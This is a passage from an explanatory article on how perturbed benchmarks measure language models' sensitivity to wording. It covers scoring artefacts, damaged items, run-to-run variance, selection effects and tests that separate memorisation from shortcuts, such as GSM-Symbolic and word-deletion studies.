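Most of these tests have one correct answer per item, unlike many requests to a chat model. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code or stories and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten new versions of each. One model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 instructions, including the originals. An LLM judge, Grok 4 Fast, scored the answers from 1 to 100.

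Scores varied less between versions for instructions with higher average scores. A straight line relating the two accounted for 70% of the variance, and Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law. But part of the relation is arithmetic, because a single failure lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation, whatever caused it. If all 11 answers score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one scores 20 instead, the mean falls to 84 and the standard deviation rises to 20.

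The scores also can't isolate the effect of wording. Some versions added several sentences of irrelevant background, and others made the request vaguer with phrases such as "if applicable". The judge compared every answer with the original instruction, so a reasonable answer to a vaguer request could lose points. The judge was also instructed to give different scores even for subtle differences, which adds more variation.

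Xie and colleagues then had a program rewrite prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. For programming tasks, this reduced the standard deviation of the judge's scores by 40% and raised the mean from 77.2 to 83.2. For creative writing, it reduced the standard deviation by 53% but lowered the mean from 78.9 to 72.6. In one example, the program replaced a request for a function that sorts a list with a request for a particular sorting method. More specific requests lead to more similar answers, so the method may help users without making the model less sensitive to wording.

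### Typos and step-by-step reasoning in newer models

Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about a point but only slightly reduced the drop caused by word-level changes. Romanou and colleagues tested the model with three such changes, since a model that reasons before answering might notice and correct a damaged word. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning (a drop of 2.79 points) and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it (2.38 points). An LLM judge also rated the reasoning about two points lower, out of 100, when the question contained errors.

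Reasoning made the drop in score larger for a newer model. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words in four benchmarks, including GSM8K. The table gives average results for two generations of OpenAI models.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop, wrong key | Drop, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
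| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 14.7 | 8.7 |

The GPT-5.4 figures come from only 100 questions per benchmark, so chance could account for several points of the gap between the two settings. The losses are surprisingly large compared with Brittlebench, where typos in about half the words lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points. One reason may be that Brittlebench's program did not alter mathematical expressions, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that failures on GSM8K mostly involved damaged numbers. If a typo changes 48 to 49, the original answer is no longer correct, and a model marked wrong may have solved the altered problem correctly.

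In the open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, filler words such as "um" barely reduced accuracy. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems and 84.0% with filler, but 70.6% with wrong-key typos and 56.9% with swapped letters.

Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised the share of GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly in every wording. On MMLU, that share fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the original wording fell by 3.0 points.

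The strongest commercial models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Higher accuracy on clean text may not bring more robustness. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off beat GPT-4o by three points on clean questions, but its accuracy fell slightly more than GPT-4o's with wrong-key typos and slightly less with swapped letters.

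## How much of a drop in score comes from the test itself?

A model's score can fall on a perturbed benchmark even if the new wording had no effect on the model. The scoring program may mark right answers wrong, the perturbation may have damaged some questions, the model may answer differently from one run to the next, or the tester may have kept the items that the model happened to fail. Few studies report enough to separate these causes from real sensitivity to wording, but a tester can estimate each one and remove much of its effect. Conversely, a weak model can look robust because it had little accuracy to lose.

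### Right answers marked wrong

Many scoring programs look for the answer in a fixed format. Suppose copper is option C in the magnet question and the program searches the reply for "Answer: C". If a change to the prompt leads the model to write "I'd pick C, copper", the program marks the reply wrong, even though the model chose the same option as before.

If a model's true accuracy is *A* and the program recognises a share *m* of its right answers, the measured accuracy is *A* × *m*, provided the program never accepts a wrong answer. When a perturbation lowers that share from *m*₁ to *m*₂, it produces a false drop of

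*A* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂).

For a model with a true accuracy of 82%, a fall in recognition from 98% to 93% looks like a drop of 4.1 points.

Some programs use log-likelihood scoring. Instead of reading a reply, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and count the most probable one as its choice. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a full sentence, because the model then gives nearly all its probability to the first word of that sentence. The tiny probabilities left for "A", "B", "C" and "D" may be a poor guide to the option it would have named.

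In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues measured how much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They varied the template, meaning the instructions, option labels and requested answer format that surround a question. They wrote 12 templates with help from GPT-4o. Some labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and some asked for the answer in a set sentence while others just ended with "Response:". The team tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice sets, which were usually scored by log-likelihood. The team then had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each written reply with the correct answer.

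The scoring method greatly affected the results for Gemma 2, one of the open models. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, which is no better than guessing, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored its answers, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of about half a point.

Rankings also became more stable. The table shows, for each scoring method, the average Spearman correlation between the rankings that different templates produced. The models are the same for both methods.

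| Benchmark | Models | Rule-based or log-likelihood scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 7 | No method available | 0.81 |

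With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. An average of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond therefore means that the models' order still varied considerably between templates after the scoring had improved. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA Diamond under the judge, but that figure isn't comparable with the 0.15 because it includes the three commercial models.

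MATH shows that a rule-based scorer can work well. Its program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts a right answer in many forms. The NarrativeQA program, however, counts shared words, so it gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the expected answer is "50 years".

An LLM judge can introduce errors. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own ARC-Challenge answers, the standard deviation of its score across templates was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o mini graded them. The two judges gave similar results for the other six models. The judge agreed closely with human graders overall (kappa of 0.92), but less so on NarrativeQA (0.67), where the human graders agreed least with each other.

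Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average scores across templates, but it doesn't settle how models respond to typos, synonyms or paraphrases, because the text of the questions never changed. Individual answers were also less stable than the averages. Human graders checked replies to 50 questions per benchmark, and their verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. With so few questions, the GPQA figure could be off by about 14 points either way, but the model clearly answered a large share of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

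The scoring method also affects the measured drop when the question itself changes. Kostić and colleagues scored the same SQuAD answers in three ways. Replacing words in the questions with synonyms lowered the average score by 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, by 3.4 points with partial credit for shared words, and by 1.8 points on a measure of similarity in meaning. The similarity measure also gives some credit to wrong answers, which makes any drop smaller, so scoring error doesn't account for all of the difference between these drops.

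To check for this problem, a tester can have people grade a sample of replies to the original and perturbed questions, then compare how often the program rejects a right answer in each group. The tester should also count replies in the wrong format separately. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, counted them for tool calling, in which a model must name a software function and fill in its inputs. Malformed output accounted for 30% of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B, 7% of those of Llama 3.3 70B and less than 1% of those of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Whether such a reply is a real failure depends on the task, since software can't run a malformed call but a person can still find the answer in "I'd pick C, copper".

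### Faulty items

Better scoring can't fix a question that the perturbation damaged. In the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, for example, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". The paper reports no human check of the reworded items, so the share of damaged items is unknown.

Simple arithmetic shows how much damaged items could matter. Let *q* be the share of faulty items, *d* the drop on the fair items and *f* the drop on the faulty ones. Then

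observed drop = (1 − *q*) × *d* + *q* × *f*.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.4% on the original MMLU questions and lost 9.3 points when synonyms replaced the original words. Suppose a fault reduces the model to guessing among four options. Its accuracy on faulty items is then 25%, so *f* is 80.4 − 25 = 55.4 points. If the synonyms had no effect on fair items (*d* = 0), the share of faulty items needed to explain the whole drop would be 9.3 / 55.4, or about 17%. With fewer faulty items, some of the drop remains:

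| Share of faulty items | Drop on the fair items, in points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3 |
| 5% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 15% | 1.2 |
| 17% | About 0 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many items are faulty. The result also depends on how a fault affects the model's answers. If it reverses the question, as a missing "not" can, a good model may choose a wrong option every time, and 12% faulty items would be enough. If the model can still correctly answer half of the faulty items it would normally get right, 23% of items would have to be faulty.

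Because all 23 models answered the same reworded questions, their results limit how many items could be faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 8.8 points from 84.9%. It lost 14.7% of its advantage over guessing, the smallest share among the models that scored clearly above chance. If every faulty item reduces a model to guessing, and synonyms don't make fair items easier, no more than 14.7% of the items can be faulty. Llama's drop on the fair items would then be at least 1.4 points. The limit is uncertain because a stronger model may recover the meaning of a damaged question when a weaker one can't.

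Annotators can estimate *q* directly by reading a sample of items, but a small sample may not show how much of the drop comes from faulty items. If they find 10 faulty items in 100, the true share could be from about 5% to 18%. Under the guessing assumption, Llama's drop on fair items could then be from zero to 7 points. If they find 40 in 400, the share is between about 7% and 13%, and the drop on fair items is between about 2 and 6 points. A tester can avoid the guessing assumption by measuring the drop only on items that annotators approved, although that also needs a large sample to be precise.

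### Variation between runs of the same question

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness they use. A model can therefore get a question right on one run and wrong on the next with no change to the text. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each run, the chance that two runs give different verdicts is

2*p*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.8, this comes to 32%.

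Chance variation between runs distorts counts of flips much more than it distorts average accuracy. Consider the invented benchmark of 1,000 items, on which 110 items flipped and the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 77%. Suppose the model always gets 760 of the original questions right and 140 wrong, and gets each of the other 100 right on 60% of runs. Its average accuracy is still 82%. If the tester runs the unchanged questions twice, about 48 items flip, 24 in each direction, so nearly half of the 110 flips could be chance. The five-point drop is much harder to explain this way, because it amounts to 50 items, and the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of only about 7.

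It distorts the brittleness share as well. In an appendix, Romanou and colleagues divide the variance into three parts,

Var(*Y*) = V_item + V_prompt + V_run,

where V_run is the variance between repeated runs of the same text. Suppose a model gets an item right on 90% of runs in one wording and 70% in another. The variance between wordings is 0.01, while the average variance between runs is (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15. With a single run of each wording, the tester would attribute all 0.16 to the wording, although only about 6% of it comes from there.

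Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the most probable token, which removes most of this variation. Chen, Qian and colleagues ran 150 unchanged tool-calling tasks ten times at temperature 0. The verdict changed at least once on 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks, depending on the model. They then compared four versions of each request, for example with extra spaces removed or a general instruction to use the tools added. The table gives the share of tasks with different verdicts, calculated from the correlations and standard deviations in the paper.

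| Model | Two runs of the same text | Two versions of the text (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all the changes in verdict between versions exceeded what chance would produce. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the text changed no more verdicts than running the same text again. A tester who ran each version only once would have blamed the wording in both cases. These percentages represent only a few tasks each, and the rewording was mild, so they don't show how the models would handle heavier changes to the text.

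Run-to-run variation can be much larger when a tester uses a higher temperature or the task is open-ended. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in output came from differences between the same model's answers to the same prompt. In these cases, one answer per prompt is a poor basis for deciding which prompt works better.

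As a control, testers need to run the unchanged question several times and compare the variation in its answers with the variation across the perturbed versions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested whether irrelevant text affects a model. They asked each benchmark question 20 times at temperature 1. They also asked the same question twice after each of ten long strings of made-up words, so both conditions had 20 answers per question.

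Even 20 answers leave a lot of noise in the result for one question. If a model succeeds 80% of the time both with and without the change, the two measured success rates will still differ by about 10 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing simulated "before" and "after" groups many times from the 20 answers to the unchanged question and averaging the differences between them. They subtracted this average from the difference they had observed with the made-up words.

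Some instability remained after the correction. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the made-up words lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 2.1 points, but its success rate on each question moved up or down by an average of 4.6 points. The newer GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points overall, while its success rate on each question moved by an average of 2.4 points. The overall averages hid these changes on individual questions, and the repeated runs show that chance alone doesn't explain them.

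A similar control can test one particular kind of change. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes an experiment on altered medical cases that collects ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the altered one. The test pools the 20 answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and checks how often the random groups differ as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, the change had an effect beyond chance. The paper then compares that effect with that of an ordinary paraphrase. Without this comparison, a tester could attribute a changed answer to a detail such as the patient's description when almost any rewording would have changed it.

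Repeated runs also make small drops easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a limited choice of questions from the noise of random answers. For a comparison on *N* items with *K* runs each,

standard error = √[(V_data + V_pred / *K*) / *N*],

where V_data is the variance of the true difference between items and V_pred is the variance from random answers. More runs reduce only the second part. Wang found that it is usually the larger one when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models fell from 11 points to 8 when Wang compared their results problem by problem, and to between 2 and 4 when he also averaged over repeated runs. Perturbed benchmarks already pair the items, so repeated runs are the main improvement left short of adding more items.

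Repeating a faulty test makes the score more precise without correcting the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random differences between items, prompts and runs, but does not remove the effect of the scoring method. Averaging doesn't repair damaged items either. The question that calls Maslow's theory the "Ladder of necessities" still has the wrong name in it, however many times models answer it.

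### Keeping the items that a model failed

Selecting only the items that a model gets right in the original wording and wrong in the perturbed one can turn chance variation into a large apparent drop. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 1,000 items right, in any wording. It answers about 800 of the original questions correctly, then fails about 160 of those 800 in the perturbed version. If the tester publishes those 160 as questions that "break" the model, the recorded accuracy is 100% on the originals and 0% on the perturbed versions. On a new run, the model would get about 128 of the 160, or 80%, right in each wording.

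A milder rule, perturbing only the questions that a model originally got right, has a similar effect. Some testers use it because only those answers can change from right to wrong. In this example they would keep all 800, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 80% even though the wording made no difference. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for unusually good results tends to do worse next time because some of those results were luck. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found this pattern when it compared models within the Llama and Qwen families. Items with low accuracy in the first model mostly improved in the second, and items with high accuracy mostly got worse. Chance didn't explain everything, because Llama got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen did the reverse.

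Searches for a successful attack have the same problem if the model's answers vary from run to run. If the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, a search that tries up to ten rewordings and stops at the first wrong answer will find one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even if wording has no effect. Choosing the worst of several perturbations also tends to overstate the drop. If six perturbations have no effect and each measured drop has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the largest of the six will average about 1.3 points.

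Choi (2025) built the *RoParQ* benchmark from questions that a model answered inconsistently. Each question came from one of four multiple-choice benchmarks and had three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a paraphrase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. A wording passed if all eight answers were right, and Choi kept the question if one or two of its three wordings passed. This rule selected 3,134 of 13,068 general knowledge questions and 7,140 of 18,542 mathematics questions.

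The model ran at temperature 0, so the variation came from the order of the options as well as from the wording. Requiring eight right answers in a row makes the rule very sensitive to that variation. Suppose all three wordings are equally hard and the model has an independent 80% chance of success with each order. The chance that a wording passes is 0.8⁸ = 0.17, and the chance that one or two of the three pass is

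1 − 0.17³ − 0.83³ ≈ 0.42.

The rule would therefore keep 42% of such questions although the wording has no effect on them. If the chance of success were 95%, it would keep 67%. Real answers to different orders aren't independent, so these figures don't show how many of RoParQ's questions were selected by chance. A control could measure this by giving the model the *same* wording three times, with a new set of eight orders each time, and counting how many questions the rule selects.

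Choi chose questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered inconsistently, which also puts that model at a disadvantage in comparisons. For each test question, Choi calculates the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, then averages the results over all the test questions. The table shows this average, converted back from the published scores for general knowledge, so lower figures mean more consistent answers. The last column shows the figures after extra training that taught each model to restate a question before answering it.

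| Model | Accuracy before training | Average deviation before training | Average deviation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 15.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.2% | 13.9 points | 13.2 points |

Llama was the least consistent of the ten models tested, and it also improved the most with training. Selecting only questions that the original Llama answered inconsistently would produce both results. Training changes which questions are difficult for a model, so the trained Llama is probably inconsistent on some questions that the original answered consistently, and the set leaves those out. The smaller improvements in Mistral and Qwen are better evidence that the training works, because the questions weren't selected using those models' answers. However, Mistral became slightly less consistent on the mathematics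 questions.

A tester can measure the drop on selected items fairly by using one set of runs to choose the items and a new set to measure accuracy on both versions. Zhang and colleagues used this method to check their figures for the tenth of questions on which each model lost the most. In the invented example, new runs would correctly show 80% accuracy in both wordings. The new figure still applies only to the selected items. If a tester keeps the most sensitive quarter of a benchmark and finds a real drop of 12 points there, the drop over the whole benchmark could be as small as 3 points.

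### Models with little accuracy to lose

Suppose rewording the questions on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, makes each of three models lose a tenth of its advantage over guessing. A model that starts at 85% loses 6 points, one that starts at 40% loses 1.5, and one that starts at 26% loses 0.1. All three are equally sensitive relative to their advantage over guessing, but comparing only the points lost makes the weakest look almost perfectly robust.

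Zhang and colleagues found a likely case of this floor effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. GPT-4.1 got only 3.8% of them right, and made-up words moved its success rate by an average of 1.0 point per question. GPT-5.4 got 11.5% right, and its success rate moved by an average of 3.1 points. On MMLU-Pro, where both models scored around 80%, the average changes were nearly the same, at 4.3 and 4.6 points.

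Random changes to a model's answers lower a high score more than one near 50%. Suppose a perturbation flips 5% of a model's answers at random, making right answers wrong and wrong answers right. A model with 90% accuracy loses 4.5 points and gains 0.5, for a net drop of 4 points. At 50% accuracy, the gains and losses cancel, and the score doesn't drop.

Dividing each drop by the model's margin over guessing gives a meaningless figure when that margin is close to zero. In the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, 0.7 points above chance, and lost 0.9 points, or 129% of its margin. An easier benchmark, on which the model scores well above chance, would measure its robustness more usefully.

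## Can a perturbed benchmark show why a model fails?

A perturbed benchmark can show that a change in wording makes a model fail, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show why. Even after a tester rules out scoring errors and faulty items, several explanations remain that all predict a drop. To tell them apart, the tester needs further tests for which the explanations predict different results.

### Four explanations of one drop

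Suppose typos lower a model's accuracy from 82% to 77%, and one of the questions it now gets wrong is "Which of these metlas is not attracted by a magnet?" The model may have memorised the original question during training and produce the right answer only when the wording matches exactly. Researchers use the term "contamination" for cases where test items appear in the training data. The model may instead rely on a shortcut, such as choosing copper whenever a question contains both "metals" and "magnet". The tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, may have split "metlas" into unfamiliar pieces. Or the typo may make the question harder for any reader, including people.

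The cause affects what the tester should do next. If the model memorised the questions, the original 82% was too high. If it uses a shortcut, it will also fail on correctly spelt questions where the shortcut misleads. A spelling corrector might fix a tokeniser problem. If people do worse too, the drop may not be a fault in the model.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
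| Memorised items | Similar questions written after the model's training data ends | Lower accuracy on the new questions, and a smaller drop from typos |
| Shortcut | A change that alters the answer but keeps the telltale word | The model gives the old answer |
| Tokeniser | Models that differ only in their tokeniser | The drop varies between them |
| Harder for anyone | The same items given to people | People's accuracy falls too |

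More than one explanation can be true of the same drop, so a positive result on one test doesn't rule out the others.

### Comparing people and tokenisers

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models' grammar with pairs of sentences and replaces common words with rarer ones. Three native English speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On the types of sentence where rarer words lowered the models' accuracy, they also lowered people's accuracy. From common to very rare words, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 points on all the judged pairs, but by 4.2 points on the pairs where at least two of the three speakers agreed with the official answer. More than a third of the drop therefore depended on pairs that people also found doubtful.

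Human scores depend on test conditions. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), 120 people answered questions about short statements. Those who couldn't reread the statement were right 73.0% of the time, less often than those who saw the statement and question together. GPT-4 scored 81%. Testers who want to know whether a perturbation is hard for people should therefore have them read the original and perturbed versions under the same conditions.

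To isolate the tokeniser's effect, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models with different tokenisers but the same architecture, training data, training budget and starting parameters. They also built a set of perturbed questions in five languages. If the same typo harms one of these models more than another, the tokeniser is the likely reason. A tester with only black-box access to a commercial model can't run this experiment, and so can usually only suspect the tokeniser.

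### Changes that should alter the answer

An invariance test, which expects the same answer after a harmless change, can't expose every shortcut. A sentiment classifier that returns "positive" whenever it finds the word "superb" will pass any test that misspells the other words in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". It will fail on "The plot is thin and the acting is far from superb", because the correct answer is now "negative" but the classifier still finds "superb".

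A contrast set is a group of such items that are nearly identical but have different correct answers. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tests Flan-T5-11B, a Google model of that period, on contrast sets from earlier work. It measures consistency, the share of sets in which the model got every item right. Consistency was much lower than accuracy on the original items, and instructing the model to reason step by step never improved consistency.

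Part of that gap arises because consistency counts a set only if the model gets every item in it right, so comparing accuracy on individual items is more informative. In the same study, the best specialised model scored only 0.3 points lower on altered film reviews than on the ordinary test set. On altered yes-or-no reading questions, the best model scored 9.9 points lower. Shortcuts are therefore a more plausible problem in the reading task, though the altered questions may also have been harder.

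### Removing the information a model needs

A tester can also delete the words that a reader needs to work out the answer. If the model still answers correctly, it must have reached the answer another way. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) applies this method to eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, and to several older models trained for particular tasks.

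The main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "The man is not holding an instrument". Without nouns, they become "A is playing a on" and "The is not holding an". A reader can no longer tell how the two are related, but "not" remains, and the people who wrote such benchmarks often used negation in contradictions.

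Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied 19 perturbations. Nine removed one or two classes of word, such as nouns or verbs, and five kept only certain classes. Three shuffled the text, one removed the premise and one swapped the two sentences. The source items came from GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes the inference benchmark MNLI, and from ANLI, whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models.

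To compare models with different starting scores, the study measures the share of above-chance performance that each model retains:

*R* = 100 × (*s*_pert − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*),

where *s*_clean and *s*_pert are the scores before and after the change and *c* is the score from guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Guessing among three answers gives 33.3%, so *R* is 39.5 / 54.5, or 72%.

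Deleting words also made some models favour one answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items and, measured by raw accuracy, retained only 22% of its performance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias where they had the answer probabilities, by subtracting each answer's average score over all items. This correction raised DeepSeek's retained share to 49%.

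| Model | *R* on MNLI without nouns | *R* on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly retained much more on MNLI than on ANLI. Grok, which reasoned before answering, was the only model that did not, but it answered only 400 items per task.

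### Memory or shortcuts?

MNLI is an old benchmark with many copies online, so memorisation might explain why models do well on it even without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation by asking a model to fill in missing words from benchmark items, measuring the probability a model assigned to the items' rarest tokens, and searching the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for runs of 13 words from the items. The search found 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation were the explanation. Models also lost about as much accuracy on items whose premises appeared in the data as on the others. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction.

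One test for shortcuts used a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It got 54.3% of MNLI items right, well above chance, so many hypotheses contain clues to their own label. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the items this classifier got right than on the rest. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed words like "not" and "never", its score fell more on the items the classifier got right. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model showed the same reversal.

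The commercial models didn't show this pattern on MNLI. When the nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on the items with clues. Memorisation therefore remains possible for these models, especially since nobody outside the companies can search their training data.

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses in two styles, one imitating MNLI and the other avoiding its best-known clues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which every label matched. This left 168 items in the MNLI style, 148 in the style that avoids those clues, and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

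| Text that remained | *R* on new MNLI-style items | *R* on new items without clues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50% to 75% | 37% to 57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42% to 59% | 62% to 74% |

Models retained about as much of their performance on the new MNLI-style items, which they had never seen, as on MNLI. If memory explained the MNLI results, they should have lost their robustness on the new items. Each model retained more on the new items than on MNLI when the nouns were missing, but all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs retained more on MNLI.

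Most of the new items had only one volunteer's label, and the hypotheses without clues were longer. But length alone doesn't obviously explain why the advantage reversed, so shortcuts are the best explanation for these items. The models could also usually answer correctly without shortcuts, scoring between 93% and 98% on intact items without clues.

Models can also use background knowledge to answer without the necessary text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the models probably already had much of the biological knowledge.

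The study concludes that robustness on familiar inference benchmarks comes from shortcuts in the data, not memorisation. It doesn't test the tokeniser explanation, which is less relevant here because the remaining words keep their normal spelling. Earlier work by Talman and others found that people struggled to label many texts with words removed, so the lost accuracy needs no special explanation.

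### New numbers in old mathematics problems

In mathematics, a tester can create unseen items by changing the numbers in a problem and recalculating the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. In another set, called NoOp, they added a statement that seemed relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

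| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training. They also proposed that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Many people have used their paper to argue against language models' ability to reason.

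In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the original scores were based on only 100 problems. An accuracy of 88% on 100 problems could easily be off by six points either way, no matter how many new versions the model answers. When they tested the 25 models one by one, three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they considered the models together.

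They also noticed that the new problems could be harder. In the template printed in the paper, a child had 62 toys in the original problem and between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5 mini would do all three sums in this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the paper's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from one template.

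In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a true reasoner should be equally accurate whatever names a problem uses, so any variation is informative. They also reported that Gemma 2 9B did 98.9% of its calculations correctly on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the difference adds only about two points of error, far less than Gemma's drop of 7.9 points. Arithmetic errors can therefore explain much of the drop in one model but little of it in another.

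Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for which versions share a template. Eight models showed a significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to look for causes. Phi-2's drop was no longer statistically significant when it wrote a program to do the sums, which suggests weak arithmetic. Gemma 2B's was no longer significant when it first listed the quantities in the problem, which suggests trouble keeping track of them. Gemma 2 9B did worse only with the original prompt, and larger numbers hardly affected it, so they suspect that it relied on learnt patterns. These diagnoses are tentative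 because, with only 100 templates, a real drop can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The statistical objections don't apply to the results for irrelevant statements, which significantly lowered every model's score. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether the statements were really irrelevant. Apple hadn't released that part of the data, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 945 problems. Together, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as much as the original paper had reported. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 statements it judged a sensible reader could safely ignore. On problems with those statements, the models lost between zero and two points, which could be due to chance.

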